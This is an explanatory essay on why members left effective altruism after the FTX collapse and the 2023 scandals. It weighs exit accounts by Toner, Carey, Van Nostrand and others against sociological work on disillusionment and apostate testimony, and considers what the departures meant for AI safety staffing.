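# Why people left effective altruism after 2022, and what their leaving meant for AI safety

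## Effective altruism, the scandals of 2022–2023, and the degrees of leaving

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that aims to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began in the late 2000s with small groups that advised people in rich countries on giving to charity. By 2022 it had become a community with its own employers, funders and conferences, and a main source of people and money for AI safety, the research, policy work and advocacy intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was the movement's most famous donor, collapsed amid fraud, and more scandals followed in 2023. Some committed effective altruists then reduced their involvement, stopped using the name or left. A number of them wrote exit accounts, first-person texts explaining why they had left the community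 or become less involved.

### From malaria nets to artificial intelligence

*What is effective altruism?*, the movement's own introduction, describes EA as both a research field that looks for the world's most pressing problems and the best responses to them, and a community of people who act on the findings. Someone can leave one without leaving the other, which makes accounts of leaving hard to compare.

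Effective altruism starts from the observation that, for the same money, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others, so choosing well can matter more than giving more. Effective altruists therefore try to compare their options with numbers and to give everyone's interests equal weight, no matter where or when they live. At first they focused mostly on global poverty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007 by two former hedge-fund employees, estimated that saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets cost about $5,500 on average. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Another Oxford group, 80,000 Hours, advised people on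 choosing careers that do good.

According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, team members of the two Oxford groups coined the name "effective altruism" in 2012, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA now runs the movement's main conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, the discussion site where many accounts of leaving the movement appeared.

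Effective altruists soon added other cause areas, their term for the problems a person can choose to work on. They looked for problems that were large, that extra effort could help solve, and that other people neglected. Factory farming met these criteria. Nearly 10 billion animals a year live and die in American factory farms, and advocates against it had $97 million a year to spend, compared with around $5 billion for pet shelters.

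AI fitted too. The leading laboratories want to build systems that match or beat people at every task. If they succeed and then lose control of those systems, or if a tiny elite keeps control of them, the harm could fall on everyone alive and on every later generation. The harm to later generations weighs most with longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument does not strictly depend on longtermism, since people alive today would suffer too, but it does depend on the problem being neglected. In the early 2020s, *What is effective altruism?* counted only a couple of hundred researchers working to keep advanced AI in line with human values, against tens of thousands making AI more powerful. One recruit to a field of 200 enlarges it by half a percent, a far larger share than one recruit could add to cancer research.

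Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the largest funder of both EA and AI safety. It funded the community as well as the research, and one of its grant programmes had the stated aim of "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". People inspired by EA helped found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and start safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Nolan and Forlini write that many others went to work at the top AI companies because they believed AI could greatly advance humanity and could also destroy it. Few other funders or employers cared about the problem in those years, and people often entered the field through EA career advice, an EA conference and an EA grant.

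For some members, effective altruism was also a social world. TIME counted more than 6,000 attendees at EA's global conferences in 2022 and at least 371 local chapters in more than 40 countries. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its reporters found effective altruists who worked together, lived together and dated one another. They described one Victorian house that regularly hosted EA events. Roughly a third of its residents were effective altruists, and AI researchers and startup founders also lived there. Several sources asked for anonymity because so few people and organisations controlled the good jobs. In such a community, a quarrel between housemates can become a problem at work, and someone who only wants to stop going to parties may worry about their next grant.

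Effective altruism has no formal membership to resign from. Julia Wise, who works on community wellbeing at CEA, told TIME that the movement has no official leadership structure and no list of members. The closest thing to membership is the Giving What We Can pledge, which many effective altruists never took.

### The events behind the exit accounts

Exit accounts draw on a common stock of events, most of them between November 2022 and November 2023.

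- **April 2022.** The Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity of which CEA was part, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences. It later sold the house for £5.95 million, as Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reports.
- **November 2022.** FTX collapsed, leaving customers, investors and lenders short of more than $11 billion. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison; Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, covers the failure of his appeal.
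- **November 2022.** The team of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away FTX money, resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, a group of five that included MacAskill, wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed.
- **January 2023.** Nick Bostrom, in *Apology for an Old Email*, disowned a message from the mid-1990s in which he had called Black people "more stupid than whites" and used a racial slur. After an investigation, Oxford University told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and that it found his apology sincere.
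- **February 2023.** TIME published the accounts of seven women who said they had experienced misconduct within the community, ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Wise acknowledged that there had been reports of harassment but questioned whether the movement itself was responsible.
- **September 2023.** Ben Pace (2023), in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, published allegations about how the founders of Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, had treated former employees. Nonlinear said that it disputed 85 claims in the post, and later published a long rebuttal.
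- **November 2023.** OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job four days later. A law firm's review traced the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and not to worries about product safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024).

These events are not equally well established, and an account of leaving that cites several of them together can hide the difference. The FTX fraud is firmly established by a criminal conviction. Bankman-Fried told customers that their deposits were safe while he channelled billions of dollars of them to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, states that he had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw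 effectively unlimited amounts. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he has since asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction.

The TIME and Nonlinear stories are based on testimony. TIME's reporters checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with other people involved in the incidents and people the women had told soon afterwards. Two women made allegations against one of the men, who denied them. Pace warned at the top of the Nonlinear post that much of the information came from a search for negative material about the founders rather than an attempt at a balanced picture. Pace deserves credit for the warning, but the one-sided search limits what readers can conclude from the post alone.

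Bostrom never disputed writing the email. It mattered to effective altruists because he was prominent in the study of existential risk, as Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* describes, and because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had first brought many of them to AI.

The facts about Wytham Abbey are agreed, but effective altruists disputed both the purchase and the later sale. Either decision could disillusion people. Open Philanthropy had granted £17.3 million (about $23 million at the time) to buy, renovate and run the house. In a Forum discussion, *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, one member counted the price in "millions of bednets". At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved, $23 million would save roughly 4,200 children. That overstates the cost, since the charity was able to sell the building, though for about a third of the grants.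 Other members were angry about the sale. In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, one argued that the decision had more to do with public relations than with cost-effectiveness, and that this was the real departure from EA principles. Another replied that a movement's reputation affects how much good it can do, so an effective altruist ought to take it into account.

Of these scandals, the OpenAI crisis had the weakest connection to EA. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA organisations, so the boardroom dispute came to count as an EA scandal. According to OpenAI's own summary, the review concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*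 (2024), Toner and McCauley wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

FTX also hurt AI safety financially. Its promises had made money for work on catastrophic risks look so plentiful that Open Philanthropy lowered its own bar for grants, and then the promised money never came. A researcher who lost a Future Fund grant in November 2022 might have left the field while still believing in EA, so any count of departures has to separate those caused by lost funding from those caused by lost belief.

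### Five things that "leaving" can mean

Disengagement, in the sense of any reduction in involvement, covers at least five different changes in a person's life.

- **Doing less.** The person goes to fewer conferences, stops reading the Forum or gives away a smaller share of their income.
- **Dropping the name.** They no longer call themselves an effective altruist, though some will still admit to being "EA-adjacent", meaning that they share the ideas, the work or the friends.
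- **Leaving the social community.** They move out of the shared house, skip the parties and let the friendships lapse.
- **Leaving an EA employer.** They resign from an organisation that belongs to the movement or lives on its money. The next job may be at an AI company, in a government or in a bakery.
- **Abandoning the cause or the ideas.** They stop believing that their chosen problem deserves their working life, or they reject EA's whole way of choosing problems.

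People can take these steps in any order, and often take only one. The Future Fund team left an EA employer in a single day without renouncing anything, and offered to keep helping grantees in a personal capacity. People can also abandon the ideas without abandoning the cause. A person can decide that weighing all interests impartially is a mistake and still work on AI safety because they want their own children to live to grow up. Another can keep every EA principle but conclude that the arguments about AI are weak, and go back to working on malaria.

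Ruth, an invented engineer, tests language models for dangerous behaviour at a research group in Berkeley in 2021. She calls herself an effective altruist, attends two EA conferences a year and shares a house with three other effective altruists. After FTX collapses, she stops going to the conferences. In the spring of 2023 she removes the words "effective altruist" from her website, and by the summer she has moved across the bay and socialises mostly with people from her choir. She has taken part less, dropped the name and left the social community. She could honestly write an account of leaving EA, and a count of conference tickets would show her as gone, but she still tests models for forty hours a week, as she did in 2021.

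Ruth's leaving may still do some harm. People heard about vacancies and met grantmakers at EA conferences and houses, so if her research group closes in 2025, she may find it harder to get another safety job than she would have in 2021. If she stopped testing models as a result, that would be a real loss to AI safety. Her move across the bay two years earlier would be only part of the cause, and it would be easy to overlook.

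A departure from the EA community is a loss to AI safety only if the person stops doing AI safety work or never starts work they would otherwise have done. Someone who quits EA after ten years of working on bednets takes nothing away from AI safety, and someone who leaves an EA charity for a government AI office may add to it. The hardest losses to see are the people who never started. A student who would have joined a university EA group, read about AI safety there and made a career of it might have read about FTX first and stayed away. That student has no job to resign from and is unlikely to write publicly about the decision.

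## How people come to leave: models of disillusionment, and how far to trust exit stories

People who never joined effective altruism are hard to hear from, and so are some who left after years in it. In July 2022, four months before FTX fell, Helen Toner published *Leaning into EA Disillusionment* on the EA Forum. Toner, who worked on AI policy and would later vote to dismiss Sam Altman, knew several people who had thrown themselves into the movement, lost faith in it and drifted away without explaining why. The essay predates the scandals, so it describes how people came to leave before they could cite fraud as a reason.

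### Infatuation, doubt and distancing

Toner's model begins with infatuation. A newcomer, often someone who lacks a sense of purpose or feels overwhelmed by the world's problems, discovers thousands of people who think about doing good in the same way, including Oxford professors and billionaire donors. They seem to have worked things out, so the newcomer decides to fit in wherever they advise. That can mean changing career, letting old friendships go and spending years recruiting others. The infatuation is strongest among the most promising newcomers, because established members praise their intelligence, offer them high salaries and quickly let them into trusted circles.

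Doubt sets in when the newcomer starts asking questions. Some of the answers make no sense. Some members turn out to believe things because higher-status people do, and others admit they have no idea. Eventually the newcomer meets the leaders whose rigour everyone was relying on, and finds them clever but less reliable than expected.

In the last phase, distancing, the person accepts that EA cannot give them what they had hoped for. They may have spent years on ideas they no longer trust, and they may now think their friends and mentors are mistaken or even doing harm. Toner thought that people commonly ended up leaving, often by gradually fading out.

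The depth of the infatuation largely determines how painful what follows will be. Someone with an unrelated job and a separate set of friends can decide that EA is badly wrong about something without much else in their life changing. For someone whose salary, home and sense of purpose all come through the movement, the same conclusion threatens all three, so they have good reason not to think it through. One of Toner's friends described feeling unable to think independently about some of the key questions. If people in this position do start to doubt, the experience can be shattering. Another friend, who read a draft of the essay, warned that they can go straight from devotion to contempt.

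Toner concluded that the people with the best-informed criticisms were unusually unlikely to voice them. Their years inside the movement had taught them where it was weak, but had also worn them out and left them with little faith that it could correct itself, so writing a long, careful critique looked like more work for an audience they had given up on.

Toner's evidence is enough to show that the pattern exists, but she drew on far too few people to show how common it is. In the comments she said she had been thinking of three to five people, and that at least three more had since told her the essay fitted them. She knew very roughly 150 to 250 effective altruists. Another commenter put the rate at about one in 50, but Toner did not accept that this made the problem rare, because she had counted only people she had talked to a lot recently. People who had left completely would not have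 seen a Forum post.

Most of the causes Toner named were kinds of overconfidence. She argued that effective altruists know very little about how to do good, given the size and complexity of the world, but often give newcomers the impression that they have it figured out. They also present weak claims as confidently as strong ones. Toner considered it well established that money spent on poverty goes further in poor countries. She thought it much less certain that AI and biological threats are the biggest existential risks, and she was warier still of telling a particular person what to do with their life. She also criticized ready-made categories, such as the division of all AI work into technical safety and governance, because newcomers absorb the assumptions behind them without noticing. Members used to answering beginners' objections can then argue away a new idea along with the familiar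 mistakes.

Toner wrote that people could work on an EA cause in a non-EA way, or keep to the edges of the community for a while, rather than accept or reject EA as a whole. She called herself "quasi-disillusioned". She agreed with her disillusioned friends on many points, but she had gone through the phases early and fast. She came out somewhat distant from the community but still wanting to engage with it.

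One commenter said the essay rang true, but saw themselves as the common factor in their own disillusionment. Over ten years they had joined social justice groups, then EA, then academic debates in economics, and had become disillusioned with each. Their complaints had seemed compelling every time, and they still thought the complaints might contain a good deal of truth. But they felt each circle's faults intensely and hardly noticed its benefits. Leaning into doubt would be bad advice for someone like that. Another reader recalled describing similar feelings to an acquaintance in his forties, who said it sounded like growing up.

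This is a good objection, but it explains less than it seems to. People who are quick to find fault can still be right. If temperament were the main cause of departures, they should be spread fairly evenly over the years, whereas a cluster after a scandal would suggest that something about the movement drove people out.

### Who writes and who goes quietly

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined who complains and who simply leaves. A customer of a declining firm, or a member of a declining organisation, can go elsewhere (exit) or try to change things (voice). Hirschman generally assumed that people give up nothing by leaving unless they feel some loyalty, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. Most people with somewhere else to go will therefore leave without complaining. Loyal members put off leaving and complain first, provided they think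 somebody might listen.

One effective altruist wrote on the Forum that they had talked to professional risk managers and then asked whether the movement relied too heavily on probability estimates. People mostly told them that this was nice and carried on as before. The member could not tell whether the advice had been wrong, already familiar or ignored. After a few conversations like that, even a loyal member may decide that speaking up is not worth the trouble.

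Hirschman and Toner both expected the most committed members, who had sacrificed a lot to join, to be slow to notice that something was wrong. Hirschman thought that once they noticed, they would fight especially hard to fix it, because otherwise their sacrifice would have been for nothing. But Toner's friends gradually withdrew, perhaps because they had already fought for change in private and lost.

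Hirschman also saw that leaving an organisation does not always free a person from its effects. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still have to live among the people it educates, so they have a reason to keep complaining from outside. Similarly, someone who leaves effective altruism because they think it is steering AI in a dangerous direction still has to live with the result. That gives them a much stronger motive to write than someone who thinks effective altruists waste money, who can stop donating and forget about them. If that is right, published exit accounts will overrepresent people who think the movement is harmful compared with people who got bored. Hirschman later added that voice can be a benefit rather than a burden, which fits a community whose members enjoy arguing about its faults.

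In *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former Catholic nun, followed people further than Hirschman or Toner did, into their lives after leaving. She interviewed 185 people who had given up a major role, including former doctors, police officers, convicts and nuns. They first had doubts, then looked for alternatives, reached a turning point that prompted the final decision, and built an identity as an ex-doctor or an ex-nun. Toner says little about alternatives, though she did urge people to keep up friendships outside EA, and she describes no turning point.

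The last of Ebaugh's stages matters most for reading exit accounts, because that is usually when people write them. Breese and Feltey (1996), summarising the process in *Role Exit From Home to Homeless*, write that people manage only over time to reinterpret their situation and say what was wrong with the role, and that at the turning point they feel a need to justify their actions and bring them into line with their beliefs. An account written two years later is therefore likely to be clearer than anything the writer thought at the time. Ebaugh's theory also suggests that most of the writers will be people for whom EA was central to their identity, since someone who only went to a few meetings has no ex-role to create and little to explain.

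Ebaugh studied people who chose to leave. Breese and Feltey applied the theory to people who had no such choice, using interviews with 102 women in shelters and transitional housing in a Midwestern city. For these women, the turning point, such as an eviction, came before the doubts and the search for alternatives rather than after them. Some departures from EA probably followed that order too. If a researcher who lost a Future Fund grant later writes a thoughtful essay about flaws in longtermism, the flaws may be real but may have had little to do with why the researcher left.

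### The dispute over ex-members' testimony

Sociologists of religion have argued since the late 1970s about whether to believe people who leave a group and then speak against it. The debate developed around deprogramming, in which parents hired someone to get their son or daughter out of a new religious movement, often by force. Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, recount the case of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna whose family brought her to a hotel room in 1975. After three nights with the deprogrammers, she signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. She had rejoined the movement by the end of the year, and later said she had signed under duress.

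With cases like hers in mind, David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia wrote in 1979 about the "atrocity stories" that former members told of the Unification Church. They argued that the stories worked by stirring people to act against the group, and that whether any of them held a kernel of truth was "irrelevant". This is defensible as a remark about persuasion, but it is a bad rule for judging evidence because it lets scholars dismiss testimony without checking it. Kent and Swanson argue that many scholars later did this.

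Bryan Wilson's *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994) is the fullest statement of the case against trusting ex-members' accounts. Wilson argued that a person who joined a group with enthusiasm and then turned on it has to explain both decisions. The easiest explanation is that their former friends in the group tricked them, since this excuses the joining and makes the leaving look like a return to sanity. Journalists reward the most lurid version, and the teller learns to rehearse it. Wilson concluded that neither a researcher nor a court could "readily" treat such a person as a reliable source. Kent and Swanson describe this as a call to avoid ex-members entirely, which is a little stronger than Wilson's wording. He also quotes an earlier passage of his own, in which he asked only that researchers use ex-members' evidence with circumspection.

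His critics replied with cases. Bromley and Shupe had cited three nineteenth-century books as examples of apostates' lurid tales. One, Maria Monk's exposé of a Montreal convent, was fiction passed off as a memoir. Another was the 1875 memoir of Ann-Eliza Young, who had left Mormonism and her husband, the church's leader Brigham Young. Kent and Swanson checked her memoir against later scholarship and found much of it accurate. She had condemned her husband's scheme for migrants to haul handcarts to Utah on a pound of flour a day. At least 220 people died on the 1856 journey, and a modern historian of the disaster agrees with her that the scheme was the worst blunder of Brigham Young's career.

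Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases between former and current members. Most of what the former members said proved credible, and the current members often lied. Two cases and a memoir, all picked by scholars with a point to make, are enough to refute a rule that excludes former members' accounts in advance, but not to establish that people who leave usually tell the truth. Wilson listed motives former members might have for distorting their accounts, but did not show how often they do so. People who stay have motives to distort too, including their jobs and friends, and Toner's account of infatuation mostly describes people who stay.

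Former members can also reveal things that nobody else will. Aled Thomas points out in *Insider Knowledge* that their accounts can include details of practices that outsiders never see. In EA, the equivalent details are fairly mundane, such as who really decided on a grant or what a manager said when an employee complained, but they may not appear in any public document.

Scholars who disagree about the credibility of leavers' accounts tend to agree that the loudest leavers are not typical. In *Moving Out*, George Chryssides describes several types of ex-member, of which the "career apostate", who writes and gives interviews about the experience, gets the most attention. Bitter Winter, an online magazine critical of the anti-cult movement, describes hostile leavers as a small but highly visible minority.

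Only part of this dispute carries over to effective altruism. People who leave generally write their own accounts, without a deprogrammer involved, so the worry about coercion mostly doesn't apply, but the worries about hindsight and self-justification do.

### A hostile account: Émile Torres

Émile Torres comes closest to Chryssides's career apostate. Torres was once a longtermist philosopher, but Current Affairs introduced Torres in *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) as a prominent public critic of both movements. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) dates the break to 2019 or soon after, so the scandals did not cause it. A colleague at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk had called EA "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but was more or less persuaded a few months later. In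 the 2026 essay, Torres calls EA a dangerous cult.

The essay's claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Torres has firsthand knowledge of the colleague's remark, and of having posted about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, which Torres says is how most effective altruists heard of it. Bankman-Fried's prison sentence is public record. The claim that William MacAskill had a $10 million budget to promote a book comes from an unnamed whistleblower at a publicity firm, who according to Torres also told the *Washington Post*. Torres at one point describes the sum as a ceiling, so actual spending may have been lower.

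Torres also makes claims about people's intentions, alleging that MacAskill and others "intentionally spread lies" about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived, and that effective altruists bought the house near Oxford in the hope of recruiting the next Bankman-Fried. The modest image was false, since Bankman-Fried lived in luxury. But whether MacAskill lied depends on what he knew at the time, which Torres could not observe. Torres's evidence for the purpose of the house is a *New Yorker* sentence about spending "thousands of dollars" on recruitment, which fits poorly with a building that Torres prices at $18.5 million.

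Effective altruists were complaining about Torres's accuracy before FTX fell. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a Forum reply to Torres's essay in the magazine *Aeon*, objected that Torres often misrepresented what longtermists believe, though it granted that some of the criticisms touched on important issues. Torres also has a financial interest, since the 2026 essay asks for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills. Wilson would have seized on that as a reason for distrust. But the movement's defenders often draw a salary from it, and a reader who discounts Torres's account because of money should discount theirs too.

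The German philosopher Max Scheler wrote in 1915 that a true apostate lives for the struggle against the old faith more than for any new one. Torres's seven years of attacks on EA might well fit that description. But Scheler offered no view on whether apostates' allegations were true, so readers still have to check each of Torres's.

### Three questions to ask of an exit account

A reader can assess much of any exit account by asking what the writer saw directly, what they inferred, and what they did afterwards. Suppose Ruth, the invented engineer who tests language models in Berkeley, publishes an essay in 2024. She writes that her manager told her to omit a failed test from a report, that EA's leaders care more about their reputation than about safety, and that this is why she left.

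Ruth heard the instruction herself, so only the manager is a better witness to it. A reader might still want to see the email or hear from a colleague who was in the room. Her claim about the leaders generalizes from one manager to a whole movement. It could be correct, but her sincerity isn't evidence for it, and ten more essays by people who had worked for the same manager would add little.

What Ruth did afterwards is useful evidence because hindsight can't change it. She has kept her job, so she probably still believes AI is dangerous. If she had quit to sell insurance, an essay that mentioned only her manager might be leaving out a larger loss of faith. But people also keep jobs to pay the rent, so her staying is weaker evidence of belief if nobody else would have hired her.

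## Accounts of betrayal and distrust of leaders

Ryan Carey (2023), who had been around effective altruism for about 15 years, wrote in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* that he still valued its goals and work and still had friends in it, but was no longer enthusiastic about it as a movement. He drafted most of the essay in February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed, and posted it on the EA Forum that September. In reply to a commenter, he explained that he had lost his feeling for the community, "at least on a gut level", but did not object to people donating or applying the ideas carefully.

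Carey thought effective altruists had contributed to the fraud. They had invested in Bankman-Fried's companies, worked for them and filled most of FTX's senior posts. His promise to give the money away and his reputation for frugality made him look trustworthy. Carey also saw his views as an extreme version of EA's. Bankman-Fried judged actions purely by their expected results, had no aversion to risk, and had argued on an internet forum about ten years earlier that stealing was not wrong in principle. Carey called this outlook "risky beneficentrism", a mixture of altruistic ambition, willingness to gamble and readiness to break rules and act alone. Effective altruists saw a poorly governed exchange in the Bahamas as a bold bet on behalf of the world, though it might have alarmed an outsider.

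Carey's complaints about the leadership mostly concern the months after FTX's collapse. CEA announced in its annual update that it had had a great year because its numbers were up, but Carey thought EA as a whole had just had its worst year. The board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, said little about FTX. The charity took months to announce its new chief executive, and members of the Future Fund's team still made up 40% of its British board for almost a year. Carey also found some leaders and grantmakers slow to change their minds, and pointed out, a little reluctantly, that much of their influence came from their positions in EA. Before one retreat for organisers, he wrote in his bio that he would like to discuss activities other than movement-building. A worried organiser reminded him that the retreat was meant to promote community-building.

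Carey's governance charges rest mostly on dates and board seats that anyone can check, but his claims about the mood depend much more on his word. He wrote that good people were burning out and leaving. David Moss, who surveys the community, had seen little evidence of this, but Carey replied that the atmosphere had been funereal for weeks in Trajan House, an Oxford building where several EA organisations had offices. His account is good evidence about people who worked close to FTX's money, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

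Carey wanted effective altruists to behave more like members of a profession, who can share methods without assuming that a colleague is honest because he is "one of us". He did not want to wind the movement down, but he predicted that communities built around single causes might eventually overtake EA.

### Elizabeth Van Nostrand and honesty in general

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had joined when EA meetings were just starting in Seattle, left more completely. She announced on Facebook in about May 2024 that she had quit. *Why I quit effective altruism* (Van Nostrand, 2024), published that October, presents a recorded conversation in which she tried to persuade her friend Timothy Telleen-Lawton to leave and he tried to persuade her to come back.

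In *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, Van Nostrand (2023) accused vegan advocates of lying about nutrition and of making it harder for others to look into the subject, because they feared what honest investigation might lead to. She thought few of them did this deliberately. She was more worried about what she called EA's "weak epistemic immune system", its members' poor record of noticing and correcting falsehoods. She used vegan advocacy as a concrete example of this problem, and conceded that the examples easiest to understand are nearly always the smallest.

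This is why FTX matters less to her argument than to Carey's. She would still have had the same reasons for leaving if Bankman-Fried had been honest. She did write that the movement had already suffered badly from its failure to detect bad actors. But if members let convenient falsehoods stand, a donor who lies about his finances is only one of the results, and imprisoning him does not change how members behave. In the conversation she also objected to how heavily and dogmatically EA recruited students, and said she would not lend her name to a movement whose real values lacked integrity.

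Critics disputed her evidence. She had organised nutritional testing, first for six people and then for about 20, and one commenter objected that such small groups could not support strong claims about the movement's roughly 3,000 vegans and vegetarians. Martin Soto, whom she had criticised by name, replied that she had strongly misrepresented him. He denied her claim that he considered "naive veganism" (a vegan diet adopted without attention to nutrition) a made-up problem, and a reader who spot-checked the passage agreed with him on that point. The mistake is awkward because her essay is about truthfulness, but her other examples do not depend on it.

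Sarah Cheng, who had just taken charge of the EA Forum at CEA, wrote the longest reply to the recorded conversation. She accepted Van Nostrand's description of student recruitment for the period when FTX money was available, but thought it was out of date. In her experience, people at CEA cared far more about honesty than people in ordinary companies. A former employer had asked her to obscure a change in payments so that customers would not unsubscribe, and none of her colleagues objected. At CEA, the chief executive, Zach Robinson, had asked her to correct a public statement about the Forum's costs because it left out overheads, which made her team look more efficient than it was. Cheng also argued that Van Nostrand had fallen short of her own standard by speaking of "obvious lies that everyone knew", which could not be literally true.

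Van Nostrand saw a pattern in which CEA started a project with good intentions, the harm came out a few years later, and a new representative agreed it was bad but blamed the old leadership. She answered by offering to bet that within three years somebody speaking for CEA would repudiate a major project begun under Robinson. Cheng was willing to bet on something, but not on that, because she felt she had no idea how it would turn out.

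In *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, Telleen-Lawton (2024) wrote that his friend Van Nostrand quit EA when she felt that her warnings kept being ignored, and that he would have quit too if he had had her experience. He stayed because he thought EA was ready for a renaissance. They agreed that he would challenge the movement to meet his standards of integrity, and leave if he gave up hope that it would. When Van Nostrand asked which EA leaders he felt closest to, he could only offer a list of friends, most of whom did not want him to discuss them in public. He took this as a bad sign for the movement's health.

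Lincoln Quirk, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures, said that he read almost everything Van Nostrand wrote about EA and sometimes cited it to other leaders. He also said that after more than a year on the board he did not know how to use his position to change EA, and that the board's members were mostly working to stay afloat. Van Nostrand replied that people close to the leadership kept asking her to believe in a hidden group who were both competent and on her side. She wrote that she would love such a group to exist but would not assume that it did. Her case fits Hirschman's account, in that she fought for change before she left. She was able to do so because she knew the movement well and did not depend on it for money.

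Another objection, from the commenter Ariel Simnegar under Telleen-Lawton's post, was that Van Nostrand had her priorities wrong. Simnegar thought someone trying to do the most good should worry far more about the suffering of farmed animals than about vegans who understate the health costs of their diet, though Simnegar did want people to be honest about those costs. But an effective altruist who lets a falsehood pass because the cause is important is doing what Van Nostrand complained of, and other members can no longer tell which claims to believe. Simnegar's better point was that one example was not enough, and that many more would have been persuasive.

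Van Nostrand kept talking about the movement after she quit. In *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* (2025), she and Telleen-Lawton recorded the beginnings of a plan to save it, and she thanked the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the movement's grantmakers, for helping to fund their work. In *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF* (2025), their guest argued that people had been unwise to demonize Bankman-Fried and that he should be free and working again, but he convinced neither of them.

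### People who expected more from the community

Carey and Van Nostrand knew the movement's leaders or could at least get their attention, but an anonymous Forum writer had no such access. This person had left a good job for EA-funded work and moved to another city, then lost most of their income when their main funder collapsed, and nobody got in touch. The writer felt deserted by people they had given a great deal to, went home, and came to doubt EA's principles as well as its members.

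A commenter compared the response to FTX's collapse with that of another community he belonged to. A scam had cost a few hundred of its members $500 or more each and stranded them in Las Vegas. Within hours, hundreds of other members were raising money and organising ways to get them home. He had expected effective altruists to do something similar after FTX, but could think of only a couple of attempts. He decided that he had misunderstood EA. He had a computer science degree and had never expected other computer scientists to rescue him, and he thought perhaps he should see EA the same way.

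Another commenter pointed out that effective altruists had set up a peer-support network and a job-matching service for people who had lost FTX grants, and thought they would certainly have helped a group stranded at a conference. Open Philanthropy also helped some grantees, case by case. People had to know about this help and ask for it, so it does not contradict the writer's statement that nobody reached out. The same commenter found EA's lack of support alienating and called it a major reason for no longer being very involved.

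In the discussion of Van Nostrand's post, a former EA group organiser said they knew university students who had helped build EA clubs and then quit because they felt betrayed by the community. This account is second-hand and doesn't say how many students quit. The organiser had also stepped down, no longer confident about helping the movement grow, but still took part in it.

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), who ran CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, describes one way in which student organisers might come to feel used. The main evidence for renewing a grant was a set of case studies of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a financial reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise, whether or not the jobs suited them. Even if nobody had lied, a student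 could later conclude that the advice had served someone else. hbesceli now thinks this arrangement was a mistake, and compares it to having a university careers adviser whose own job depends on which careers the students choose.

### A trust problem

hbesceli worked at CEA from 2016 to 2021 and again from 2025 until March 2026, and published the essay two months after leaving. It is hardly a letter of resignation from EA. hbesceli still cares about the community and wants somebody to look after it, but thinks CEA is looking after the wrong thing.

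hbesceli reads CEA's strategy as treating the aftermath of FTX mainly as brand damage, to be fixed with better publicity. hbesceli objects that EA was involved in FTX as well as harmed by it, because its leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried. hbesceli thinks members who then lost some of their trust in those leaders were at least partly right, and that better publicity cannot restore this trust because the members did not lose it through a misunderstanding. Effective altruists also rely heavily on one another's judgement, since nobody can work out every question alone, so bad judgement can harm them more than most people. hbesceli would put governance, openness and accountability ahead of growth.

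In the comments, Carey wrote that EA had once offered trust and intellectual life "all in one package deal", but that people now had to look for them separately, and probably outside EA.

Others thought hbesceli had mistaken a personal feeling for a fact about the movement. Arden Koehler, another long-standing member, agreed that there had been a fallow period after FTX but thought EA had recovered. The veterans she knew had stopped posting on the Forum and going to local groups, but still worked on important problems and discussed them with each other. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that raising a question doesn't help unless someone acts on it, and asked for evidence of where her team was harming the community. Tristan Katz found very little evidence in the essay, though he too wished that leaders had accepted more responsibility after FTX. A former CEA employee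 suggested that at some point people have to accept that there was one bad actor and get back to work.

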